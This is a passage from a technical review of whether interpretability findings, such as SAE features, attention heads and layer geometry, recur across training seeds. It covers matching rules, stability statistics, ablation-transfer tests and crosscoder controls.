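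Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two components the same, and treats other kinds of correspondence as additional support. Function also matters most for an edit, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, but an experimenter can search each new run for the head with the right function and ablate it wherever it is.

Previous-token heads are a favourable case for similarity between seeds, since almost any language model benefits from knowing which word came before. Less basic mechanisms could vary more. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. Researchers should not treat a circuit found in that model as an account of the disease unless the circuit recurs when they retrain the model from different starting weights.

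### Why training might converge

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from comparing the geometry of whole layers. Kapoor and colleagues fitted three kinds of map to bring one run's activations as close as possible to another's. A linear map could stretch and mix the neurons freely, a Procrustes map could only rotate or reflect the layer, and a permutation could only reorder the neurons. The Procrustes map worked almost as well as the linear map in image classifiers and across seeds of Pythia-160M. Most of the difference between runs that a linear map could remove was therefore a rotation or reflection.

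Permutations scored lower but still beat chance in convolutional networks. To test whether individual neurons matched, Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network and repeated the comparison. In VGG19, a standard image classifier, the permutation scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 across layers before the rotation and from 0.17 to 0.56 after it. The rotation made no detectable difference in vision transformers, which suggests that separately trained transformers do not share a set of axes, at least in the part of the network measured.

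One explanation for convergence is that harder tasks have fewer good solutions, so two networks that succeed at a hard task are likely to be similar. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn this idea into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant shift turns one run's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual neurons match except for their order and scale.

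Their first theorem shows how weak alignment can force strong alignment. Many networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so each neuron's output bends where its input crosses zero. In the two-neuron example, run A's outputs bend where a₁ = 0 or a₂ = 0, but run B's bend along the diagonals between those lines. A linear map cannot move or remove a bend, so the two layers no longer match after the ReLU. If two runs match exactly both before the ReLU and at the next layer, their bends must be in the same places, so their neurons must correspond.

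This holds only for neurons that the task requires. Suppose any network of the given architecture needs at least m neurons in a layer of width d to reach a certain loss. Then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons must have counterparts. If a task requires 600 neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% of the layer's neurons have counterparts.

A second theorem drops the assumption that adjacent layers match. If two networks match at the final layer and have no redundant neurons, the match extends back through the earlier layers. The exceptions occupy so little of the space of possible weights that a random draw would have zero probability of hitting one. Training does not draw weights at random, though, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it might favour the exceptions. They also have not measured how close real networks come to having no redundant neurons, but they expect m/d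 to be moderate or high in many cases because larger models keep improving.

The GPT-2 results seem to count against that expectation. The theory predicts that attention heads and feed-forward neurons will match across separately trained transformers, but Gurnee and colleagues found only 1% to 5% of those neurons to be universal. Either the layers of separate GPT-2 runs are too far from a linear match, or the task forces the models to use only a small share of their neurons. Nandan and colleagues' ablation result, if it holds up, would fit the second explanation.

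The theory does not predict matching axes in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Yamins and Nayebi note that Kapoor and colleagues got their negative result from the residual stream of vision transformers, so it is consistent with the theory. Steering vectors and concept erasers usually act on the residual stream too, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to transfer unchanged between separately trained networks.

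*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides evidence that more demanding training makes separately trained networks more similar. Park trained small transformers on statements about city geometry, much like those in Yang and Park's experiment, but varied how many kinds of geometric task the statements covered. Models trained on a single task had quite different internal geometry, even when only the seed differed. With two or three tasks, average CKA rose to about 0.85 in the middle and later layers, even between models that had no task in common, and variation between seeds fell. Low accuracy does not explain the differences between single-task models, because they were already accurate on their own tasks, except for one task that models could not learn when trained on it alone.

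Park's result is encouraging for larger models because general text requires a language model to do many things at once. But the result comes from an artificial world with three seeds per condition, and CKA cannot show whether the models also share neurons or small subspaces.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that task difficulty is the main cause, and attribute most of the convergence to the shared inputs and architecture. In their image classifiers, nearly all the alignment appeared in the first pass through the data, long before accuracy peaked. In Pythia-160M, alignment peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, although the model kept improving up to 300 billion. This timing is good evidence that runs don't become alike only as they approach a final solution. It is weaker evidence against task difficulty in general, because one pass through ImageNet is already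 more than a million images, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may miss later changes that matter for the task.

Shared inputs would also help explain why the agreement weakens on unusual data. When Kapoor and colleagues tested their classifiers on 17 sets of altered or unfamiliar images, the early layers stayed aligned but the deeper ones diverged, more so on datasets where accuracy fell further. Two runs matched on ordinary text may therefore match less well on the inputs used to test an edit.

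### Which levels recur best

Whole-layer geometry recurs most reliably between seeds, as long as the comparison allows for a rotation. It is also the least specific measure, because a layer can match almost perfectly and still lack the direction that an edit needs. Judging by the previous-token heads, simple functional roles also recur well, but researchers have to find them again in each run. Individual neurons recur least reliably, and even in the more favourable GPT-2 results, about 95% have no close counterpart.

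Small subspaces probably lie in between, and they may be the most useful level for concept editing. Li and colleagues found subspaces shared across networks in the early layers of image classifiers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that in toy models and Pythia-70M, feature directions from different seeds match only after a suitable rotation. If so, tools that work on activations, such as probes and steering vectors, should transfer between seeds better than ablations of particular components, once an experimenter has corrected for the rotation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in which features that rarely reappear under a new SAE seed still concentrate in subspaces that do.

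## Sparse autoencoder features under a change of seed

Retraining an SAE on a fixed model's activations takes little enough compute to repeat dozens of times. Because the model does not change, any disagreement between the resulting SAEs must come from SAE training.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation a into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

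z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature has one row of W_enc, which determines when it is active, and one column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. To ablate a feature, an experimenter sets its strength to zero, which takes that much of its direction out of the result. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to minimise

loss = ‖a − â‖² + α R(z)

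The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. In the older ReLU SAEs, σ is the ReLU function and R(z) is the sum of the strengths, called an L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need this penalty.

An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so very different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss function's many local minima. The starting weights influence which minimum training reaches.

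### Matching the features of two SAEs

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this twice, once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

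Their main comparison used two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia 160M. Only 42% of the features were shared. Most feature pairs were either close matches or nearly unrelated, so borderline cases have little effect on this figure.

When Paulo and Belrose compared one SAE with eight other SAEs instead of one, about 35% of its features still had no counterpart in any of them. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each new SAE, only about 1% would be unmatched (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some features must therefore recur reliably while others almost never do. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

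Many of the unmatched features are easy to interpret, so they can't all be dismissed as noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 87% accuracy which texts would activate it. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and was active on fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Features that recurred in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but a researcher with only the second SAE might never have learned that the country-name feature could be found.

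The overlap between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose added features or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. The overlap of only 30% mentioned earlier came from the larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

That last finding is disputed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues propose run-to-run consistency as a standard measure of SAE quality, and find that TopK SAEs were the more consistent type in the settings they selected. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the SAEs had different numbers of dead features, which never activate and which some comparisons leave out.

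### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

Estimating how often a feature reappears takes more than two SAEs, because a single comparison shows only whether the feature has a match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For each of the 16,384 features in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75.

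Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable. The stable ones often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The unstable ones tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor".

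To compare how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen features in the SAE. They ablated four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often and less strongly. They then put the rebuilt activation back into GPT-2 and measured the model's next-token prediction error. Ablating many unstable features increased the error only slightly, while ablating far fewer stable ones increased it much more.

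This is reassuring for anyone who wants an SAE to summarise what a layer does on ordinary text, but less so for concept editing. On average, the unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, so removing one could change the output completely on those tokens and still barely affect the average over all tokens. Anyone removing a rare concept therefore needs to test the edit on texts that contain it.

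Longer training did not solve the problem. The unstable share fell early on, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made more difference, as these results for the same layer and number of features show:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
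| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Variance explained measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. In this comparison, the SAE types with more stable features, including those trained with L1, explained less variance. The results support Paulo and Belrose's finding that L1 training produces more stable features.

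### Why one share is 42% and another 75%

The average reappearance rate is the share of one SAE's features that have a match in another, averaged over many other SAEs. It is the same kind of quantity as the 42% and 30% figures, but the experiments behind them differed in several ways at once.

| | Pythia 160M | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
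| Activations | Feed-forward output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
| Features per SAE | 32,768 | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Rule for a match | Encoder and decoder agree, both cosines at least 0.7 | Same | Nearest decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 |
| Share matched | 42% | 30% | About 75% |

Requiring one-to-one pairs makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to the Hungarian algorithm, they got almost the same set of matched features, and Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice hardly mattered. Requiring the encoder vectors to match as well could matter more, since it can only lower the share of features that match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining one measure for features with a sufficiently close neighbour and a stricter one for features whose encoder and decoder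 pairings agree.

The number of features probably explains part of the gap too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many features active at once. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match rate for an SAE with 15 features. But larger SAEs are not always less stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M but fell from 8% to 5% at layer 7 of GPT-2.

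Model size predicts overlap even less reliably. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller models, but *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21% of features recurred across three seeds in a much smaller model, with 14.5 million parameters. Nobody has varied the model, the number of features and the matching rule one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the difference between 42% and 75%. Researchers therefore can't assume that a match rate from one setting applies to another.

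### The same subspace without a single match

A low match rate can also mean that two SAEs describe the same part of activation space with different directions. Suppose a model uses three features of film reviews: f₁ for approval, f₂ for strong feeling and f₃ for the mention of a star rating. The first SAE finds them exactly, along the axes of a three-dimensional subspace:

f₁ = (1, 0, 0), f₂ = (0, 1, 0), f₃ = (0, 0, 1)

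The second SAE finds these directions:

g₁ = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), g₂ = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), g₃ = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The g directions also have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so they span the same subspace as the f directions. But each f has a cosine of 2/3 with two of the g directions and −1/3 with the third. The best match for every feature is therefore 0.667, just below the threshold, so none of the three features counts as recurring. With a threshold of 0.65, all three would.

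The difference matters once somebody edits the model. To keep the arithmetic simple, let an edit project out a direction completely, with the same formula as for the sentiment direction. (A real SAE cannot give a feature a negative strength, so it would need extra features to cover the same subspace.) The table shows what happens to a review with pure approval and to one with pure strong feeling:

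| Activation before the edit | Remove f₁ | Remove g₁ | Remove all three f's or all three g's |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (5/9, −4/9, 2/9) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (−4/9, 5/9, 2/9) | (0, 0, 0) |

Removing all three features makes the same edit in both SAEs, but removing just one does not. As with the rotated neurons earlier, ablating g₁ leaves more than half of the approval in place and disturbs the other two features. An editor using the second SAE might wrongly conclude that this model has no clean direction for approval, because none of that SAE's features isolates it.

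A pair that passes the threshold can have a milder version of the same problem. If an activation lies entirely along one feature, projecting out a partner with a cosine similarity of 0.7 leaves 51% of the activation's squared length. Partners can also be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) found that removing one partner changed the output in nearly the same way as removing the other for only 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the setting.

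Sparsity should favour the first SAE in this example, because it can rebuild (1, 0, 0) with one feature while the second needs all three. Yet training does not always settle on the simpler list. Gerasimov and colleagues tested one possible reason with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They created 100 true features, 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 crowded into a single plane, and made each activation by adding up eight of them. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. The crowded features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces that the SAEs learned for them were more alike than expected by chance.

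The unstable features in GPT-2 behave somewhat similarly. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also account well for the unstable features of other SAEs. This suggests that SAEs trained from different seeds often divide up a shared region differently, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature.

The shared region is also much larger than the one in the example. By the paper's measure of effective dimension, the unstable features fill roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of a vector's squared length on average, so some overlap between seeds is inevitable. Removing that many dimensions would also not be a targeted edit. The finding would be useful for editing only if it held for small subspaces tied to one concept, which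 this experiment did not try to isolate.

### Good scores without the same features

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds activations and how well its features perform on standard tests. An SAE can do well on both without having reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. The smaller budgets often came close to the full one on reconstruction and several other tests, including some that involve ablating features. The features themselves were much less alike. By Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, this was the share that matched in Gemma 2 2B:

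| Training activations | TopK variant (BatchTopK) | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The experiment varied the amount of data rather than the SAE seed itself, so these shares are not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia. They may also overstate how much SAEs with different seeds would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. That would be extremely unlikely with independent starting weights, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights.

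Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data will eventually make features from different seeds agree, but only under strong conditions. Training has to find the best possible solution, and the features have to be identifiable, meaning that every best solution contains the same features apart from their order. If two different lists of features are equally good, different seeds can still produce different lists, however much data is used.

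### Attempts to make SAEs agree

The most direct remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the extra compute required as a drawback.

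The second drawback, which matters more for editing, is that the pooled SAE did slightly worse than a standard one on two tests of ablation, although it did slightly better on tests of how easily its features can be interpreted. Its score for removing a misleading cue from a classifier fell from 0.269 to 0.258, and its score for affecting one class without disturbing others fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The differences are small, but they give no reason to think more reproducible features make better edits.

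Another approach restricts which directions an SAE may learn. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. On the image model DINOv2, ordinary TopK SAEs had an average cosine of about 0.5 between matched features, and the restricted SAEs had a much higher one.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue convincingly that the improvement came from something else. The archetypal SAEs all started with the same decoder directions, which a clustering algorithm had computed from the data, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same shared start, they agreed even better than the archetypal ones. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched features, where 0 means identical:

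| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Archetypal SAEs trained from different random starts on Pythia 160M became more alike during training, but only about half as fast as ordinary SAEs. The tests covered only one class of images and one layer of a small language model, so the archetypal restriction might still help elsewhere.

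Their broader point, which applies to any remedy, is that agreement between runs is evidence about the model only if the runs could have disagreed. Starting SAEs from the same directions makes them agree in much the same way as reusing a seed does, and that agreement is little evidence that the features are the right ones. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which probably gave an earlier team accidental help in matching features between neighbouring layers.

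Two further remedies leave the starting weights random. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs to rebuild each activation from only the first few features in a list, varying the cut-off so that the most useful features come first. They prove that perfect training would recover the true features in the right order if the activations are sparse sums of features with only one valid decomposition. On artificial data built that way, the average cosine between matched features from different seeds rose from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma 2 2B, features early in the list were more stable than those of a similar existing method, but average stability across all 4,096 features was lower. The method may therefore suit researchers who only need the most prominent features.

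The other remedy ties each feature's encoder vector to its decoder vector by forcing their dot product to be 1. In standard SAEs, this dot product is near zero for many features, so the direction that activates the feature has little to do with the direction it adds. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report that SAEs with the constraint were more alike across seeds on Gemma 2 2B and reconstructed activations better. In a test of removing misleading cues by ablation, the constrained SAEs beat standard ones on Pythia 160M at every level of sparsity, but on Gemma only when more than about 110 features were active at once. Of the remedies that change how a single SAE trains, this one has the most encouraging results, but they come from the paper that proposed it and cover only two models.

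### A useful decomposition, not an inventory

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model. A complete list would support strong safety claims, such as that a model has no mechanism for lying. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is better seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. There are many ways to divide the space into categories and subcategories, and no single one is the true division.

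There is strong evidence that the features in a single SAE are not a complete list of the model's features. If two SAEs trained on the same activations each contain interpretable features that the other lacks, neither list is complete. So failing to find a deception feature in one SAE is weak evidence that the model has none.

The stable features are harder to dismiss as arbitrary. About half of the features in the GPT-2 experiment came back in at least 95% of runs, despite different starting weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable features fell sharply. Recurrence therefore depends on something the trained model has learned, although a recurring feature may still combine several concepts or capture only part of one. Automatically written explanations were a poorer guide to what the model had learned,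 since they could score well even for features of the random model.

Both Song and colleagues and *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommend reporting feature stability alongside reconstruction quality. For an edit, the reappearance rate of the feature being removed is more useful than the average over the whole SAE. An experimenter can estimate this rate by retraining the SAE a few times on the same activations with different seeds and checking each new SAE for the feature. If it keeps reappearing, the direction is probably not an accident of the SAE seed. But because all of these SAEs are trained on the same model's activations, the result is not evidence about a model trained from another pretraining seed.

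## Whether removing a matched feature has the same effect

Two SAE features can add the same direction but be active on different inputs. Suppose one SAE has a feature that adds the approval direction whenever a film review praises anything. An SAE trained from another seed has a feature with the same decoder direction (cosine 1), but it is active only on praise for the acting. On a review that praises only the camerawork, ablating the first feature removes the approval, while ablating the second does nothing. Paulo and Belrose partly guard against this by requiring the encoder vectors to match too, but a cosine above 0.7 is only indirect evidence of what an edit will do.

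### The output test

The range of 12% to 70% mentioned earlier comes from experiments in which Li compared the effects of the edits themselves. Li used two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which cut an image into a grid of patches and compute a vector for each patch at every layer. These vectors play the part that token activations play in a language model. The output test takes two SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds and has four steps:

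1. Run an image through the encoder and record the output, meaning all the vectors after the last layer.
2. Ablate a feature by subtracting what it adds (its strength times its direction) from every vector at the edited layer. Run the later layers and record how the output changes.
3. Restore the original activations and ablate the feature's match from the other SAE in the same way, using the strengths that the other SAE computes.
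4. Compare the two changes.

Because each ablation subtracts only one feature's contribution, the SAEs' reconstruction errors don't enter the comparison. If δ is the change from ablating the feature and δ′ the change from ablating its match, the output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where both sums run over all the test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. Identical changes give an error of 0, and a match whose removal does nothing gives an error of 1. If the two changes are equally large, they must point within about 29 degrees of each other to pass.

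The error also depends on which feature comes first. If ablating the second feature has half the effect of ablating the first, in the same direction, ε is 0.25 and the pair just passes. If the order is reversed, the second effect is twice the first, so ε is 1 and the pair fails.

### How many matched pairs pass

Li tested three combinations of encoder, layer and SAE size, training five SAEs from different seeds for each. Li sampled 128 features from every SAE and matched each one with a feature in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per combination. The SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Li trained them on 4,000 photos and used a separate 500 for the output test.

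| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average active features per vector | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (11.9%) | 1,057 (41.3%) | 1,790 (69.9%) |
| Strong matches (both cosines above 0.7) | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Strong matches that fail | 208 (41%) | 281 (21%) | 226 (11%) |

Someone who retrained the SAE at DINOv2 layer 6 and ablated the matching feature would therefore make a noticeably different edit about 88% of the time. Most of these failures are unsurprising because the two features were only weakly matched, and no weak match passed in any of the three settings. But 208 of the 512 strong matches at that layer also failed, so counting the features that recur under the usual cosine rule can considerably overstate how many edits carry over.

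The passes were concentrated in certain features. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. If each pair had an independent 11.9% chance of passing, the expected number of such features would be about 0.13 (640 × 0.119⁴). Some features therefore support a reproducible edit under every SAE seed tested.

Li's controls suggest that pairs are unlikely to pass by accident. In one control, the second SAE kept random decoder directions and trained only its encoder and biases. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. In another, Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed across the two settings where Li ran this control. A third control paired each feature in the original SAEs with another feature's match, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed.

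To isolate the problem with comparing directions alone, Li copied each SAE and kept every decoder direction but reassigned the encoder vectors among the features. Every feature then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1 that responded to different inputs, and none of these pairs passed.

### What Li planned in advance

Before measuring the main settings, Li chose the 0.25 bound, the controls with random directions and random data, and three comparisons. Li had developed the test partly on a separate setting, in which 40.5% of pairs passed. The control with reassigned matches, the pass rates at other bounds and the layer error described below all came after Li had seen the results.

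Matched pairs passed more often than control pairs, but this was the only one of the three planned comparisons that clearly succeeded. For the second to succeed, the output test's results on two halves of the photos had to agree with each other more than a simple rule based on the two cosines agreed with the test, by a set margin. That margin was met in one setting, by a single pair, and not on a new set of photos. The third comparison, of whether passing features keep the same meaning across seeds, could not be made because the photo labels identified too few features.

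Changing the bound changes the pass rates but not the order of the settings. The rates are 7.5%, 33.7% and 61.1% with a bound of 0.1, and 16.3%, 46.3% and 74.9% with a bound of 0.5. There is therefore no single rate at which ablations carry over. The right bound depends on how much error is acceptable for a particular use.

### A cheaper check at the edited layer

The output test is slow because it runs the later layers for every ablation. Li's layer error makes the same comparison before those layers run. On a given vector, one feature adds z·d and its match adds z′·d′, where z and z′ are their strengths and the directions d and d′ have length 1. The squared distance between these contributions is z² + z′² − 2zz′c, where c is the decoder cosine. Summing over all vectors and dividing by the total of z² gives

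layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here ρ is the cosine between the two features' lists of strengths across all the vectors, so it is high when they are active in the same places and in similar proportions. The remaining term, r, is the length of the match's list divided by the length of the first feature's list, and it measures whether the two are equally strong overall. The table applies the formula to four invented pairs:

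| Pair | r | c | ρ | Layer error | Result at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar directions, similar activity | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.195 | Pass |
| Similar directions, different activity | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Fail |
| All praise, and praise for acting | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | Fail |
| f₁ and g₁ from the rotated example | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 | Fail |

Only ρ differs between the first two rows, and that changes the result from a pass to a clear failure. The third row assumes that praise for acting accounts for half the places where the general praise feature is active, at equal strength. Ablating the narrower feature misses half of the effect, so the error is 0.5 even though the directions are identical. The last row uses the two SAEs that represented one three-dimensional subspace with different directions, and assumes that the underlying features are uncorrelated and vary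 equally. In that case, ablating g₁ is a worse approximation to ablating f₁ than ablating nothing.

The formula also helps explain why so many strong matches fail. For given values of c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.866. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has a layer error of at least 0.51, even if both features are active in exactly the same places. The usual threshold is too lenient for treating two features' ablations as interchangeable, though it may be reasonable for deciding that the features are related.

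Li found that the layer error predicted the output test well. With the same bound of 0.25, it was wrong for 34, 23 and 34 of the 2,560 pairs in the three settings. A rule that required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 was wrong for 57, 66 and 86. Comparing directions is therefore quite informative if the thresholds are strict and the encoder vectors are included. But at DINOv2 layer 6, the layer error took only about 0.01 seconds per pair beyond the shared computation, while the output test took more than a second, so there is little reason to use the cosines instead of the layer error when the activations are available.

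Later layers can still enlarge a small difference. One pair at DINOv2 layer 11 had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on photos that Li had not used before. Accepting a pair like this is worse than rejecting a good one, because the experimenter who accepts it relies on an edit that has a different effect. Li recommends screening pairs with the layer error and running the output test on those whose final effect matters.

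### Features split across several others

A feature might lack a good match because the other SAE splits it across several features. To allow for this, Li approximated each original feature's contribution with a fitted weighted sum of the contributions of all features in the other SAE, then subtracted that sum instead of the single match's contribution. The number of passing pairs rose only slightly, from 304 to 345 at DINOv2 layer 6 and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11. At most 11 weak matches passed in any setting.

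This is evidence against simple splitting, but it doesn't rule out a shared subspace. In the rotated example, removing all three features is the same edit in both SAEs, but no fixed weighting of the g features reproduces the removal of f₁ alone. The best weights leave a layer error of about 0.59. A fairer test for a shared subspace, which Li did not try, would ablate a whole group of features in each SAE and compare the results.

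### Features that recur without a detectable effect

Li's test shows whether two ablations have the same effect, but even if their effects match perfectly, both may be irrelevant to the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. The clearest example comes from crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on the activations of two models at once. Researchers use them to look for features specific to one model, such as those that fine-tuning added.

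Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a copy fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Using crosscoders, they found features that seemed specific to one of the two models and that recurred across crosscoder seeds. If these features were responsible for the fine-tuned model's behaviour on mathematics, ablating them should have changed that behaviour more than ablating random features of similar magnitude. They detected no such difference in 100 paired comparisons.

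A sample of 100 could miss an effect of a few percentage points, so this result alone would not be decisive. The controls, in which both sides of the crosscoder received activations from the base model, make the argument much stronger. When the two sides received identical activations, none of 12 crosscoders produced any model-specific features. When they received different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as in the real comparison, and these recurred about as reliably across seeds. Since there was only one model, none of these features could explain a difference between models. They recurred because the two halves of the data differed systematically and every crosscoder learned from the same halves.

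If a feature recurs across seeds, something in the training data or the activations reliably produces it, but this doesn't show that the model uses the feature for a particular task. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that stable features had a greater effect, but this was an average over many features and all kinds of text, so a stable feature may still have no role in mathematics.

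Other experiments have found features with large causal effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports ablating nine features linked to one in-context learning task, where a language model works out what to do from examples in its prompt. On examples the model had answered correctly before the ablation, accuracy fell to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6% on average. This comparison is needed because removing any active features can damage a model.

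Crosscoders can find such features too. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, report that a small set of features specific to a model trained with reinforcement learning mediates tool calling in Qwen2.5-3B. They used a different kind of crosscoder on a different model and task, so their result doesn't contradict Fujisawa and Kondo's, but it suggests that the null result for mathematics should not be extended to every feature that fine-tuning adds.

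### Evidence from language models

Li's pass rates come from vision encoders and one type of SAE, so there is no good reason to expect the same percentages in a language model. A direct comparison may be forthcoming, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites an anonymous benchmark, under review, that uses ablation and substitution to test SAE features matched across seeds.

The closest published experiment on language models varied the type of SAE instead of the seed. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, so features for the same word are easy to compare across SAEs. They ablated each feature and measured how much the model's score for that word fell. In Gemma-3-1B, the fall was significantly larger than for random features in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope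 SAEs, but in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs. A researcher using only GemmaScope SAEs might have concluded that single-word features matter in relatively few of this model's layers.

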